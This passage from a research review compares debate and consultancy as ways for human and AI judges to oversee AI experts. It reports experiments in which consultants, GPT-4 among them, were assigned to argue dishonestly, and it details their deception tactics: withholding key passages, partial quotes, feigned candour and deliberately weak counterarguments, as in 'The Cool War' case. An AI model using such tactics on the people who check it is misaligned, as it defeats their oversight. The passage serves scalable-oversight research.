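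Human debaters in New York deceived their judges in 40% of dishonest consultancies, and GPT-4 did so in 13%. GPT-4-Turbo, with its drafts selected for persuasion, was nearly as effective at deceiving judges as the trained human debaters. The experiment was therefore a much fairer test of questioning than the earlier sessions with GPT-4, and in it debate again had an advantage over consultancy.

### How the judges found it

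After the fourth pilot, 16 of the 21 judges filled out a survey. Three-quarters said debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and 19% said the two were about the same. Four in five said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% would have liked debates to run for more than three rounds.

The survey took place before the main test, when debates still gave judges more text than consultancies did. The three most recent pilots had also been entirely static. Apart from the training and screening weeks, judges had questioned consultants themselves only in the first pilot. Their survey answers therefore mostly describe reading an exchange with a consultant and are little evidence of how hard it was to conduct one.

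### Could a few skilled questioners close the gap?

Accuracy varied very widely from judge to judge when the consultant was dishonest, but only about as much as in debates when the consultant was honest. If some judges really are much better at catching dishonest consultants, an organisation could find them and give them the work, or study what they do and teach it to others.

The required improvement is large but not absurd. The error figures suggest that the average judge believed about 92% of honest consultants and saw through about 64% of dishonest ones. To match debate's accuracy, a judge who still believed 92% of honest consultants would need to see through 84% of dishonest ones.

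Chance alone, however, would produce much of this pattern, including a wider spread of scores against dishonest consultants than in debates. Each judge met only 11 or 12 dishonest consultants in the main test. If all 21 judges were equally skilled, with a 65% chance of catching each one, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and at least one judge would probably score above 90%. For debates, the standard deviation would be about seven points, because each judge saw twice as many debates and accuracy was closer to 100%.

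The spread also combines static and interactive sessions. The judge asked no questions in about half of them, so a high score could reflect careful reading or a general distrust of consultants as much as good questioning.

A better test would identify the most accurate judges in interactive consultancy on one set of questions and check whether they also outperformed the other judges on a second set. Part of this test needs no new experiment, because Khan and colleagues released their human data, including 2,362 verdicts from the pilots. However, only two of the seven pilots included interactive sessions, which leaves few verdicts per judge. A stronger test would give judges feedback and let them ask more than two questions, since they can hardly develop or show skill at questioning otherwise.

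A questioner skilled enough to handle today's consultants may need to improve to stay as accurate against more persuasive ones. In a separate experiment with 32 questions, the researchers replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and both were significantly less persuasive to human judges as consultants. Debates between these weaker models also led to less accurate verdicts than debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. With AI judges, consultancy became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive.

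Combining several judges' verdicts improved accuracy more reliably than any individual talent the researchers could identify. When they pooled the verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also improved accuracy in consultancy, though debate remained more accurate. Part of the gain in consultancy probably comes from hearing both sides. The software chose the consultant's side at random for each session, so in a group of five judges there was a 94% chance that each answer had been argued to at least one of them.

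## Human studies since 2025 on contested and factual claims

Judges in the reading experiments had no opinion about the stories before a session began, but people who check an AI model's answers often already have an opinion on the question. Three papers since 2025 report experiments in which people judged questions about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used statements about little-known technologies. *Confirmation bias* describes two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

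| Experiment | Human judges | Could they question the AI? | Could they look things up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 claims | 68 | Yes, in both protocols, with two chances to get an answer | No access to the sources |
| Carro and colleagues | 80 in consultancy, 92 in the main debate condition | In consultancy, between three rounds; in debate, no | Forbidden |
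| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | 192 | Yes, as often as they liked | Forbidden |
| *Confirmation bias*, second experiment | 106 | No | Yes, about 20 minutes of web research per question |

None of these experiments compared judges who questioned an advisor with judges who heard the same advisor and asked nothing, so U in the recovery formula is still unknown. Like the New York study, the COVID-19 study measures what an opponent adds when judges can already ask questions. Carro and colleagues compared asking questions with hearing an opponent. The second *Confirmation bias* experiment covers only reading one side and checking it.

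### Another ten-point gap

For the COVID-19 study, the researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The study used 121 claims, each either true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisors, and then answered again.

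The advisors' citations were weaker evidence than the verified quotes in the reading task. The researchers supplied web sources for both versions of each claim, and the sources for the false version included misinformation. A dishonest consultant could therefore cite a real page that contained false information, and the judge had only the consultant's account of it.

| Judges | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after | Debate's final lead |
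|---|---|---|---|
| All (448 sessions per protocol) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10 points |
| Mainstream (227 and 232) | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical (221 and 216) | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |

The paper's June 2025 version reports a ten-point advantage for debate, while the abstract of its NeurIPS version gives a range of 4 to 10 points. Only AI judges rated the climate claims in the earlier version, and the later one added human judges. The ten-point advantage is the COVID-19 result, so the lower end of the range presumably comes from the climate claims.

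The 15.2 and 4.7 points in both abstracts are differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, not gains from debate. Sceptical judges gained seven points from debate and five from consultancy. The 4.7-point difference in their final accuracy is not statistically significant (p = 0.2 in the text, although a figure caption gives p < 0.01). The researchers also could not show that debate's advantage depended on prior belief (p = 0.13).

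A more serious problem is that the judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers invited only 51 of the 68 back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better. Accuracy before the sessions was similar in the two protocols, which suggests that the selected judges did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Comparing the debates with only the consultancies of those 51 judges would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

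### Questions in place of an opponent

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing whether questioning a single advocate can replace an opposing debater. Their consultancy judges questioned one consultant in a live chat, while their debate judges read a finished debate and could not ask questions. Each person judged only one session. Claude Opus 4.5 played every consultant and debater, writing up to 100 words in each of three rounds.

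Judges chose between two statements on a subject such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules or exascale computers. The experts' only advantage was that they knew more than the judges, as they had no hidden text to quote from. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

In consultancy, human judges' accuracy fell from 51.25% (41 correct answers out of 80) to 48.75% (39 out of 80). In the same paper, the accuracy of an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, fell similarly, from 51.5% to 48%, when the researchers gave it prior beliefs in its instructions.

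Judges who read a debate improved from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028), but they started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of the rise may be a return to the average. Their final score, 53 correct answers out of 92, is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25). The result counts against the idea that questions can replace an opponent, but 172 people judging one session each are too few to settle it.

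The study had 507 participants, and its other conditions tested further uses of debate. Judges who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject scored 58%, again not significantly above chance. When the researchers grouped debate judges in threes and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%, or from 46% to 65% with votes weighted by confidence. Letting judges discuss a debate left accuracy at about 62% but raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. The researchers did not test voting or discussion among consultancy judges.

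### How judges lost correct answers

Both studies recorded judges' answers before and after each session, so the table can show corrected mistakes separately from abandoned correct answers. Corrected mistakes are given as a share of judges who started out wrong, and abandoned correct answers as a share of those who started out right.

| | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
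| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream judges, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Technology statements, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Technology statements, debate | 35% | 11% |

Judges corrected similar shares of their mistakes in consultancy and debate, but they abandoned correct answers about three or four times as often in consultancy. The technology figures are based on small numbers (18 of 41 judges in consultancy and 4 of 38 in debate), but the COVID-19 study shows the same pattern with different claims and a different model. Sceptical judges are the exception, since their changes of mind did not differ significantly between the protocols.

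When a dishonest expert attacks a correct belief in a debate, the opponent defends it. In consultancy, the judge has to defend it alone, by asking questions that the consultant then answers. The consultant may be able to win just by sounding better informed than the judge, without hiding a particular passage.

Judges did not notice this. In the technology study, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 in consultancy, more than in debate, although their accuracy fell slightly. The COVID-19 study measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% gives 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

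### When the consultant agrees with the judge

Judges draw on their prior beliefs when they question an advocate. One pair of technology statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. Whoever defended the false statement had to argue as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A judge who remembers Concorde can expose this argument by asking about it, but a judge who already thinks such aircraft never existed has no reason to ask.

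The COVID-19 results allow a rough test of this idea, because they separate sessions by the consultant's side and the judge's first answer.

| Consultant defended | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct | 135 | 90% |
| Correct answer | Wrong | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong answer | Correct | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong answer | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

Judges did worst when a dishonest consultant defended a mistake the judges had already made, correcting it in only 17 of 90 sessions. This is consistent with people questioning mainly what they doubt, but does not prove it. The researchers did not report whether judges asked fewer or softer questions when they agreed with the consultant, and people may keep a mistaken belief even when they question the consultant well.

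The result in the third row is worse for questioning. These judges started with the right answer, faced a consultant who disagreed with them, and had two chances to get a reply. They had good reason to press for evidence, yet they gave up the correct answer about half the time. They could use their doubts to decide what to ask, but they had nothing reliable to check the replies against.

With the rows combined, judges believed 84% of honest consultants and 63% of dishonest ones. Dishonest consultants did much better here than in the reading experiments, where they deceived judges in 40% of sessions or fewer. Outside knowledge evidently did not make up for the other differences between the studies. The judges here were online workers without the New York group's long training, the claims were disputed, and no system verified the quotations, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

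Sceptical judges saw through 47% of dishonest consultants and mainstream judges only 29%, while the two groups believed honest consultants about equally often (82% and 86%). People who distrust official accounts of the pandemic may also have been slower to trust a fluent AI advisor. If so, the sceptical judges' higher rate would reflect general wariness and would not show that they asked better questions.

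Judges' confidence in their first answer also mattered in consultancy. Among judges who started with the correct answer, 41% of the least confident abandoned it, compared with 27% of the most confident. In debate, the figures were 12% and 13%. In this study, a single advisor most often misled the unsure judges, who have the most reason to consult one.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

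The consultants in these two studies were wrong half the time by design. *Confirmation bias* tested a setup closer to everyday use, in which the model gives its own answer and is right on three out of four questions. This setup resembles open consultancy. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They could question it freely and typically spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers also taught them to cross-examine the model by asking about single facts, posing each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, or resetting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

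Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answer every time (p = 0.007). They were right on about 82% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly and 38% of those it had got wrong. If the model had been wrong half the time, the same rates would give an accuracy of 60%, the same as judges achieved with the COVID-19 consultants. However, people who expected more errors might have trusted the model less.

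The researchers read all 72 conversations behind the 38% figure. In 20 of them, the model changed its mind and supported the correct answer. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, looked it up against the rules or apparently chose it by mistake. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. Questioning therefore seems to have exposed the error in about a fifth of the 192 cases that contained one.

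Even that success may not carry over to a dishonest consultant. GPT-3.5-Turbo was not trying to mislead participants, and the researchers warn that a competent deceiver, or a model that is consistently mistaken, would contradict itself less. Participants could also reset the model, which judges in ordinary consultancy cannot do, so it could not remember its earlier answers and stay consistent with them.

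Half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before asking anything. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73% with the arguments and 69% without). But participants who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating. The result does fit the earlier finding that two consultants who never reply to each other can provide much of debate's benefit, and a case for the other answer gives a judge something to ask about.

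Some participants also knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI model became more accurate by imitating their questioning. The offer had no significant effect on their answers, and nobody earned the bonus. One person came close, raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers think this person's long exchanges helped mainly by giving the model more room to reconsider, as step-by-step reasoning does.

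They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had done better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This weakens the case that cross-examination explained the good results. Participants may have done well by answering what they knew and accepting the model's word on the rest. The finding doesn't show that longer conversations did harm, since harder factual questions probably led to more discussion. In the new experiment, longer conversations did not predict lower accuracy.

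### Research instead of questions

In the second experiment, participants could not question the model. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their initial view, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI tools. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

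The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, about the same as the model's own 75%. In the first wave of participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and relaxed the rules on research time. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be useful, so this was a weak test of whether good guidance would help.

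Researching the question on the web made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in the wave where they were paid for accuracy. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirms several true details in an explanation may come to trust its false conclusion. But the web may also be misleading or hard to understand on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations.

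Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so its results cannot show that seeing the model's answer first did harm.

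## What judges asked and how consultants answered

The New York study shows in detail what judges asked consultants. Michael and colleagues published 28 transcripts, 13 of them from consultancies, along with advice from their feedback meetings, where participants reviewed sessions that had gone wrong and compared tactics.

These 13 consultancies can show how a tactic works but not how often it works. Only three have a dishonest consultant. The researchers picked two of those by hand, one where the judge failed and one where the judge succeeded. The third, with GPT-4 as the consultant, comes from a random sample. All five human consultancies in that sample happened to have honest consultants.

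Several tactics relied on the two position numbers attached to every highlighted quote, which counted words and punctuation marks from the start of the story. A quote marked 2936–2942, for example, was six words long. Judges could not read the text between two quotes, but they could tell from the numbers how long it was. Consultants could also type out passages without highlighting them. These did not count toward the 500 characters of quotation allowed in each speech, but the judge had no proof that they were accurate.

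### Asking for more of the story

The simplest tactic is to demand more quotes, and participants advised judges to push for a lot of evidence. This teaches the judge more about the plot, but not much about whether the consultant is honest. An honest consultant can usually respond with new passages that fit together, but a dishonest one can respond too if the story contains a few lines that seem to support the wrong answer, and can repeat the best line when new ones run out. In the failed case, which concerned Fetler's "The Cool War" (1963), the consultant used the same remark by the spy Pashkov in five of eleven speeches.

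More material from one side can also make a judge too accepting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared AI judges that read only a consultant's opening with judges that also read its later speeches. With the extra speeches, the share of correct answers rejected fell from 10.8% to 0.8% for a Gemini model and from 21.0% to 2.5% for Claude Opus. But both models also accepted more wrong answers.

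A judge can learn more from a quote by asking the consultant to extend it to positions the judge names, so that the consultant no longer chooses where the passage begins and ends. An honest consultant can supply the missing text, even if it is dull. In a consultancy on "The Soul Eaters", the judge asked what came between two quotes about a spaceship's engines and its magnetic plates, and the honest consultant replied that only a full stop separated them. The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 41% to 90% after that speech, though the speech also cleared up other points.

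A dishonest consultant can quote the damaging words, ignore the request or fill in only part of the gap. Because the numbers are fixed, a partial answer leaves a smaller gap that the judge can still see. Participants also suggested asking the consultant to explain the new text, which might force a dishonest consultant into a contradiction.

A gap in a quotation is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest consultants often skip words to save quotation space. One honest consultant quoted a law in three pieces and left out only the words "he would otherwise have had to" between two of them. The judge learns more from how the consultant responds when asked for the missing text.

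Participants also suggested asking for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned. The judge could choose places that seemed likely to matter, choose at random, or ask for one block from the beginning and one from the end. Because the judge controls the selection, honest and dishonest consultants who comply will return the same text, and neither can cherry-pick. But the reply hurts a dishonest consultant only if it contains contrary evidence, which it seldom will, because each reply holds less than 2% of an average story.

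### Asking about the other answer

The most direct question a judge can ask is whether anything in the story supports the other answer. Participants warned that this might not work, and they suggested two ways for a dishonest consultant to respond. The consultant could lie and say that the story contained no such evidence. But the judges knew that the wrong answer was meant to be tempting, so they might wonder why it had no support, and a flat denial could look suspicious. The consultant could instead appear to comply by offering a weak piece of evidence and explaining why it is weak, which seems more candid.

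An honest consultant gives the same kinds of reply, because the evidence for a wrong answer may really be thin or missing. In a consultancy on "The Desert and the Stars", the judge had to decide whether the highest position held by any woman was servant or farmer. The judge asked whether the story mentioned farmers at all. The honest consultant said no and quoted the two passages about farming, neither of which involved women. The judge accepted this with 98% confidence but noted that the consultant could have left out key evidence. Asking about a particular word was sensible because it drew a definite claim from the consultant, but the judge could not search the story for the word.

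A judge can instead ask for evidence against the other answer. Participants thought this made it harder for a dishonest consultant to evade the question, because saying that something is not in the story no longer answers it. The dishonest consultant has to find a passage that seems to contradict the correct answer, while an honest one may be able to quote a passage that settles the question.

Asking an honest consultant to disprove the other answer is unfair when the story never addresses the matter. In "Out of the Iron Womb!", the correct answer was that readers never find out why a murderer was after the main character, and the wrong answer was that the murderer was a rival of the character's company. The judge asked GPT-4, which was arguing for the correct answer, to show that the murderer was not a rival. GPT-4 could only reply that the story mentioned no rivalry. The judge put 99% on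 the wrong answer, partly because GPT-4 had never disproved it, and scored worse than −6.6.

Participants also recommended that judges tell the consultant how the other answer could be true and ask for a response. They found that this made consultants, honest or not, work harder to disprove the judge's version, which gave judges more chances to catch a lie. An honest consultant can often answer with a specific passage. In "Manners and Customs of the Thrid", the question was why an alien government had not put two prisoners to death. The judge guessed that the ruler had ordered their execution and that they had outwitted him. The honest consultant quoted the actual punishment, confinement on an island out of everyone's sight. Over three speeches, the judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 50% to 89%.

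If a judge asks a dishonest consultant about a rival account that is accurate, the consultant has no passage to quote against it and must repeat old evidence or misuse new evidence. But a judge who has seen only one side's quotes may not know enough to think of the accurate account.

The last tactic is to ask the consultant to argue the other side. An honest consultant risks little by doing so, because the best case for a wrong answer should be weak. In a GPT-4 consultancy on "The Cool War", the judge told the model, which was defending the correct answer, to pretend to be a debater for the other one. It offered a single quote and then explained why its own answer fitted the story better. A dishonest consultant who argued the other side well would reveal the truth, so it has an incentive to argue badly or refuse.

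In a GPT-4 consultancy on the story "Hagerty's Enzymes", the judge ordered the consultant to argue the other side. GPT-4 replied that the story contained no evidence for that side. The judge took the reply as sincere and gave GPT-4's answer a 99% chance of being correct. The answer was correct, but participants had recommended the same reply to consultants who were lying.

### The invoice in "The Cool War"

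In the human consultancy on "The Cool War", a dishonest consultant got past several of these tactics. The consultant argued that Pashkov armed two Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, but Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats.

The first three speeches dealt mainly with Pashkov's mission and his visit to the Cubans' room. In the third, the consultant typed out a sentence in which Pashkov pockets an invoice, but didn't highlight it. The sentence was half of the clue the judge needed, but the judge never asked why Pashkov wanted the invoice.

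After the fourth speech, the judge was still at 50% and asked what a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer, since there had to be something. The consultant appeared to comply, mentioning that the authorities later caught the Cubans with the arms, but called the other answer a "tough sell". About 320 of the roughly 480 characters the consultant highlighted in this speech were from a conversation between Pashkov and a surgeon about the expression on his face. The quote about the arrest then broke off mid-sentence, and the consultant said they had run out of space and could highlight the rest next time.

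The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer and asked for a fuller summary instead of the rest of the quote. The summary went from the Cubans' room to the kidnapping at the hospital and left out the stolen car in which Pashkov plants the invoice. After returning to 50%, the judge asked for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500. The consultant supplied both, but neither could help because Pashkov plants the invoice about halfway through the story, at position 3711 of about 7,600.

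In the last three rounds, the judge asked twice for clearer evidence of Pashkov's intentions, then for proof that the man in the Cubans' room was really Pashkov, since an American colonel in the story has taken on his appearance. The consultant kept returning to the same conversation with the Cubans. The judge and consultant were friendly throughout, and the judge apologised for one question. Participants warned judges not to believe a consultant merely for engaging with them. The judge ended by giving the wrong answer a 60% probability, still suspecting that the consultant might be hiding evidence. The score was about −1.8, including a 0.5 penalty for time.

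In the full text of Fetler's story, three of the consultant's highlighted quotes began or ended within a few sentences of strong evidence for the right answer, so the judge came close to seeing that evidence.

| What the consultant quoted | What lay just outside the quote |
|---|---|
| Pashkov's assistant checks the kidnapping plans (from position 2951) | Just before, Pashkov expects contraband he has ordered for the Cubans to "fall to local authorities by tomorrow" |
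| Pashkov enters the hospital room (from 3760) | Just before, he leaves the Cubans' invoice on the front seat of the stolen car |
| The authorities arrest the Cubans (up to 5858) | Just after, the Cubans claim that "a fat little Russian" framed them |

At any of these points, quoting about 225 more characters would have reached the evidence, though that is much easier to see with the whole story at hand. By the end of the sixth speech, the judge had more than 20 highlighted quotes to choose from and no particular reason to extend the first two in the table. There was more reason to extend the quote about the arrest, because it stopped mid-sentence and the consultant had offered to finish it. The judge pressed hard for evidence but did not ask for the rest of that quote.

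Asking for text by position did work on the dishonest debater in the debate on the same question. The judge asked twice for everything between positions 2021 and 2123, and the debater eventually quoted the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge also told the honest debater that proof of Pashkov framing the Cubans would settle the matter. The honest debater answered with the passage about the car seat, and the judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 60% to 99%. The judge in the consultancy could have asked for the same proof, but only the consultant could have supplied it, and the consultant would have lost by doing so.

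### Seven missing words in "Muck Man"

The successful case concerns Dodge's "Muck Man" (1963), in which companies redesign people's bodies for work on other planets. The question was what the primary benefit of becoming one of these "changelings" seems to be. The consultant argued for superhuman powers. The correct answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, because the companies attract few volunteers even with high pay, and a law lets convicts serve one year as a changeling instead of five years of rehabilitation.

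| Consultant's speech | What it added | Judge's confidence in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | 55% |
| 1 | A fragment about the advantages of changeling bodies | 40% |
| 2 | An argument that shorter sentences were only a secondary benefit | 50% |
| 3 | The words before the fragment, and examples of special abilities | 30% |
| 4 | Part of an interview between a doctor and the main character, Asa | 45% |
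| 5 | A claim that becoming a changeling was always voluntary | 25% |
| 6 | The law about convicts | 35% |
| 7 | Text on either side of a seven-word gap | 60% |
| 8 | The seven missing words | 90% |
| 9 | No important new evidence | 90% |

The judge leaned slightly towards the right answer at first, because it seemed unlikely that someone would invent it as a distractor. The consultant's first speech included a fragment at positions 837–844 about the greater "advantages of changeling bodies" on distant planets. The judge asked twice for more of the text around it. The consultant supplied the words before the fragment but none after it.

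The judge then noticed that the doctor who interviews Asa is "assigned to his case", and asked what sort of case this was and whether people usually wanted to become changelings. The consultant replied that becoming one was always voluntary and quoted a rule about informing candidates of the risks. This was the judge's lowest point, at 25%.

The judge next asked for most of the text between the fragment and the interview. The consultant quoted the law about convicts, but started at position 866. The text from 844 to 866 was still missing, so the judge put it at the top of the next list of requests. The consultant then quoted positions 846–852, a clause about the misfortune of the development companies, and 860–865, "High pay lured few." The consultant quoted positions 852–859, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", only after the judge insisted on the complete passage.

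The consultant had room for the missing clause. Its seventh speech used only about 320 of the 500 available characters, and the clause would have taken 44. The judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 35% to 60% before the clause appeared, so the partial reply was informative in itself.

The judge exposed a different kind of trick by asking to extend another quote. The consultant had suggested that free people became changelings to improve their looks, and quoted a line about bulging biceps. The judge asked for the text before it, which was about regenerating organs, a separate treatment. After reading both passages, the judge gave the consultant a full alternative explanation and asked what was wrong with it. The consultant fell back on Asa's personal reasons for wanting new powers, and the judge stopped at 90% confidence.

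The judge never saw some of the contrary evidence. The judge had also asked for the text after position 1198, where the doctor describes how well changelings can jump. In Dodge's story, the doctor immediately adds that "we can't make you like the sight of yourself" and that he cannot guarantee Asa's survival. The claim that the change was always voluntary would have been less convincing beside a later scene, in which a doctor drugs Asa during what Asa thinks is a physical examination, and Asa then realises that nobody gets a chance to back out.

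After nine speeches, the judge scored about −0.55, well above the −1 they would have scored by stopping immediately at 50%. The time penalty made up about 0.4 of the loss. Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical of consultancies. It required a patient judge and a consultant who gave in to the judge's requests a few words at a time, though the consultant could have ignored them.

### Why GPT-4 gave itself away

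Participants had a separate list of tactics for GPT-4. They recommended asking about the other answer, because the model's replies often revealed its dishonesty, and asking for a summary of the whole story, because a dishonest GPT-4 might include the correct answer in it. They also treated speeches with few quotes, or quotes unrelated to the argument, as a sign of dishonesty. To get more information from the model, they asked for bulleted lists or threatened to vote against it unless it replied only with quotes. If this produced little information, they advised judges to consider stopping with low confidence.

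The model's instructions probably contributed, along with its training to be helpful and honest. Michael and colleagues told GPT-4 never to concede its answer, but they also told it to support everything with evidence. They gave it two sample consultancies and pointed out how directly the consultants in them engaged with the judge's requests. In their feedback sessions, the human participants had discussed hiding evidence and denying that it existed, but the instructions mentioned neither tactic. A request to argue the other side therefore created a conflict between the model's task of winning and its instruction to be responsive. A consultant with more ruthless instructions, like the one Khan and colleagues used, may not have this weakness.

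A revealing answer helps only if the judge acts on it. In one consultancy on "The Spy in the Elevator", the question was why a man never leaves his apartment building. GPT-4 had to argue that he was locked in, when the correct answer was that he was afraid of radiation. The judge threatened to vote against GPT-4 unless it produced new evidence, and it responded with "fresh evidence" that included a passage it had already quoted. But when the judge asked for a summary, GPT-4 wrote that fear of radiation after a war had led people to live in isolated buildings. The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 50% to 99%.

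If the judge had stopped there, the score would have been about −0.1. But the judge asked who had locked the man in, and GPT-4 described how a spy had taken over the lift that day. After five more answers, many of them about the history of the radiation, the judge put 80% on the wrong answer and scored about −2.8. The summary had revealed the truth early, and the later questions gave the consultant a chance to persuade the judge otherwise. Mistakes like this may help explain why judges' results varied much more with GPT-4 consultants than with human ones.

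### What the judge could check

Some tactics require the judge to see more of the evidence than others. In these sessions, the judge saw only verified quotes and the numbers showing where they came from.

| Tactic | What the judge can check |
|---|---|
| Demand more quotes | Whether the words are genuine, but not whether the selection is fair |
| Extend a quote at named positions | Whether the reply is complete |
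| Request a passage from an unmentioned part | Whether the passage comes from the right place |
| Ask for evidence for the other answer | Whether any quotes are genuine, but not whether better evidence exists |
| Ask for evidence against the other answer | Whether the quoted words really contradict it |
| Put a rival story to the consultant | Whether the reply fits the passages already quoted |
| Have the consultant argue the other side | Whether any quotes are genuine, but not whether the consultant is trying |

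Asking the consultant to extend a quote and asking for passages from unmentioned parts of the text depend most on this partial view. Both requests need a fixed text, system-verified quotes and position numbers that the consultant cannot change. If the platform had shown whether quotes were verified but not their positions, the judge in "Muck Man" could not have seen the seven-word gap. Asking for evidence against the other answer and proposing a rival story also work better with verified passages, because the judge can use them to test the reply or work out a plausible story.

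A judge can ask any expert on any subject to give evidence for the other answer or to argue the other side. A judge could do so even for the COVID-19 claims, where no system verified what the advisors cited. But a competent liar can deflect either request with a denial or a deliberately weak argument, and participants reported success with these requests mainly against GPT-4.

Even with position numbers, a judge can only spot gaps near the passages the consultant chose to quote. The seven missing words in "Muck Man" began eight positions after a fragment in the consultant's first speech. If the consultant had quoted a line from elsewhere in the story instead, the judge would not have seen that gap.

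## AI models as the questioners

Language models can also act as the judge, which makes experiments cheap enough to run on hundreds of questions. Researchers can then vary one feature at a time, such as how often the judge can ask a question. But a model may ask different questions than a person would and accept different answers.

### An AI judge in the reading task

In their 2024 study, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge consultancies and debates in which the experts were other copies of the same model that had read the story. The judge was right in 54% of consultancies and 76% of debates. It scored 48% with no expert and about 92% with the whole story. By the formula in the first section, 54% accuracy means that the judge believed honest consultants only eight percentage points more often than dishonest ones. For the study's human judges, the difference was 56 points.

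Poor questions were probably not the main reason. In static consultancy, human judges also read GPT-4-Turbo's questions, and they were still far better at deciding whether to believe the consultant.

When Khan and colleagues gave several AI judges identical transcripts of 400 questions, the stronger judges were clearly more accurate in debate but barely more accurate in consultancy. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on the same transcript raised accuracy by about four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting cancels out random errors, so most of the judge's errors in consultancy must have been ones it repeated each time.

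The researchers also let GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters, which lowered the accuracy of every AI judge that read those debates. Human judges had been equally accurate in debates with and without questions.

### What extra rounds did

Khan and colleagues then extended both protocols to as many as six rounds. In debate, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. In consultancy, where each extra round adds a question and an answer, accuracy rose.

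Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive as the rounds went on. The researchers suggest that asking questions makes the judge less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whoever is addressing it. The drop for both kinds of consultant fits this idea, since a judge that was only learning more about the story should have come to trust honest consultants more. But with equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, losing trust in both equally can't raise accuracy, so the judge must also have lost more trust in the dishonest ones.

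The experiment does not isolate the questions, because a longer consultancy also contains more quotes and more argument.

Khan and colleagues show the gain in a chart but give no figures for it, and they do not report that consultancy caught up with debate. At three rounds, consultancy trailed debate by 22 points. The judge believed honest consultants eight points more often than dishonest ones, and that difference would have had to be 52 points for consultancy to match debate.

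### Nine tasks and one standard request

Kenton and colleagues (July 2024) tested whether such results held outside science fiction stories. Their consultant was Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 or the small open model Gemma 7B. They drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets.

| Kind of task | Subject matter | What the judge could see |
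|---|---|---|
| Extractive (3 datasets) | Stories, Wikipedia articles, experts' explanations of science answers | The question, both answers and whatever the consultant quoted |
| Closed (5 datasets) | School mathematics, formal logic, exam questions, common misconceptions, graduate-level science | Everything the consultant could see |
| Multimodal (1 dataset) | College-level questions with images | Everything the consultant could see |

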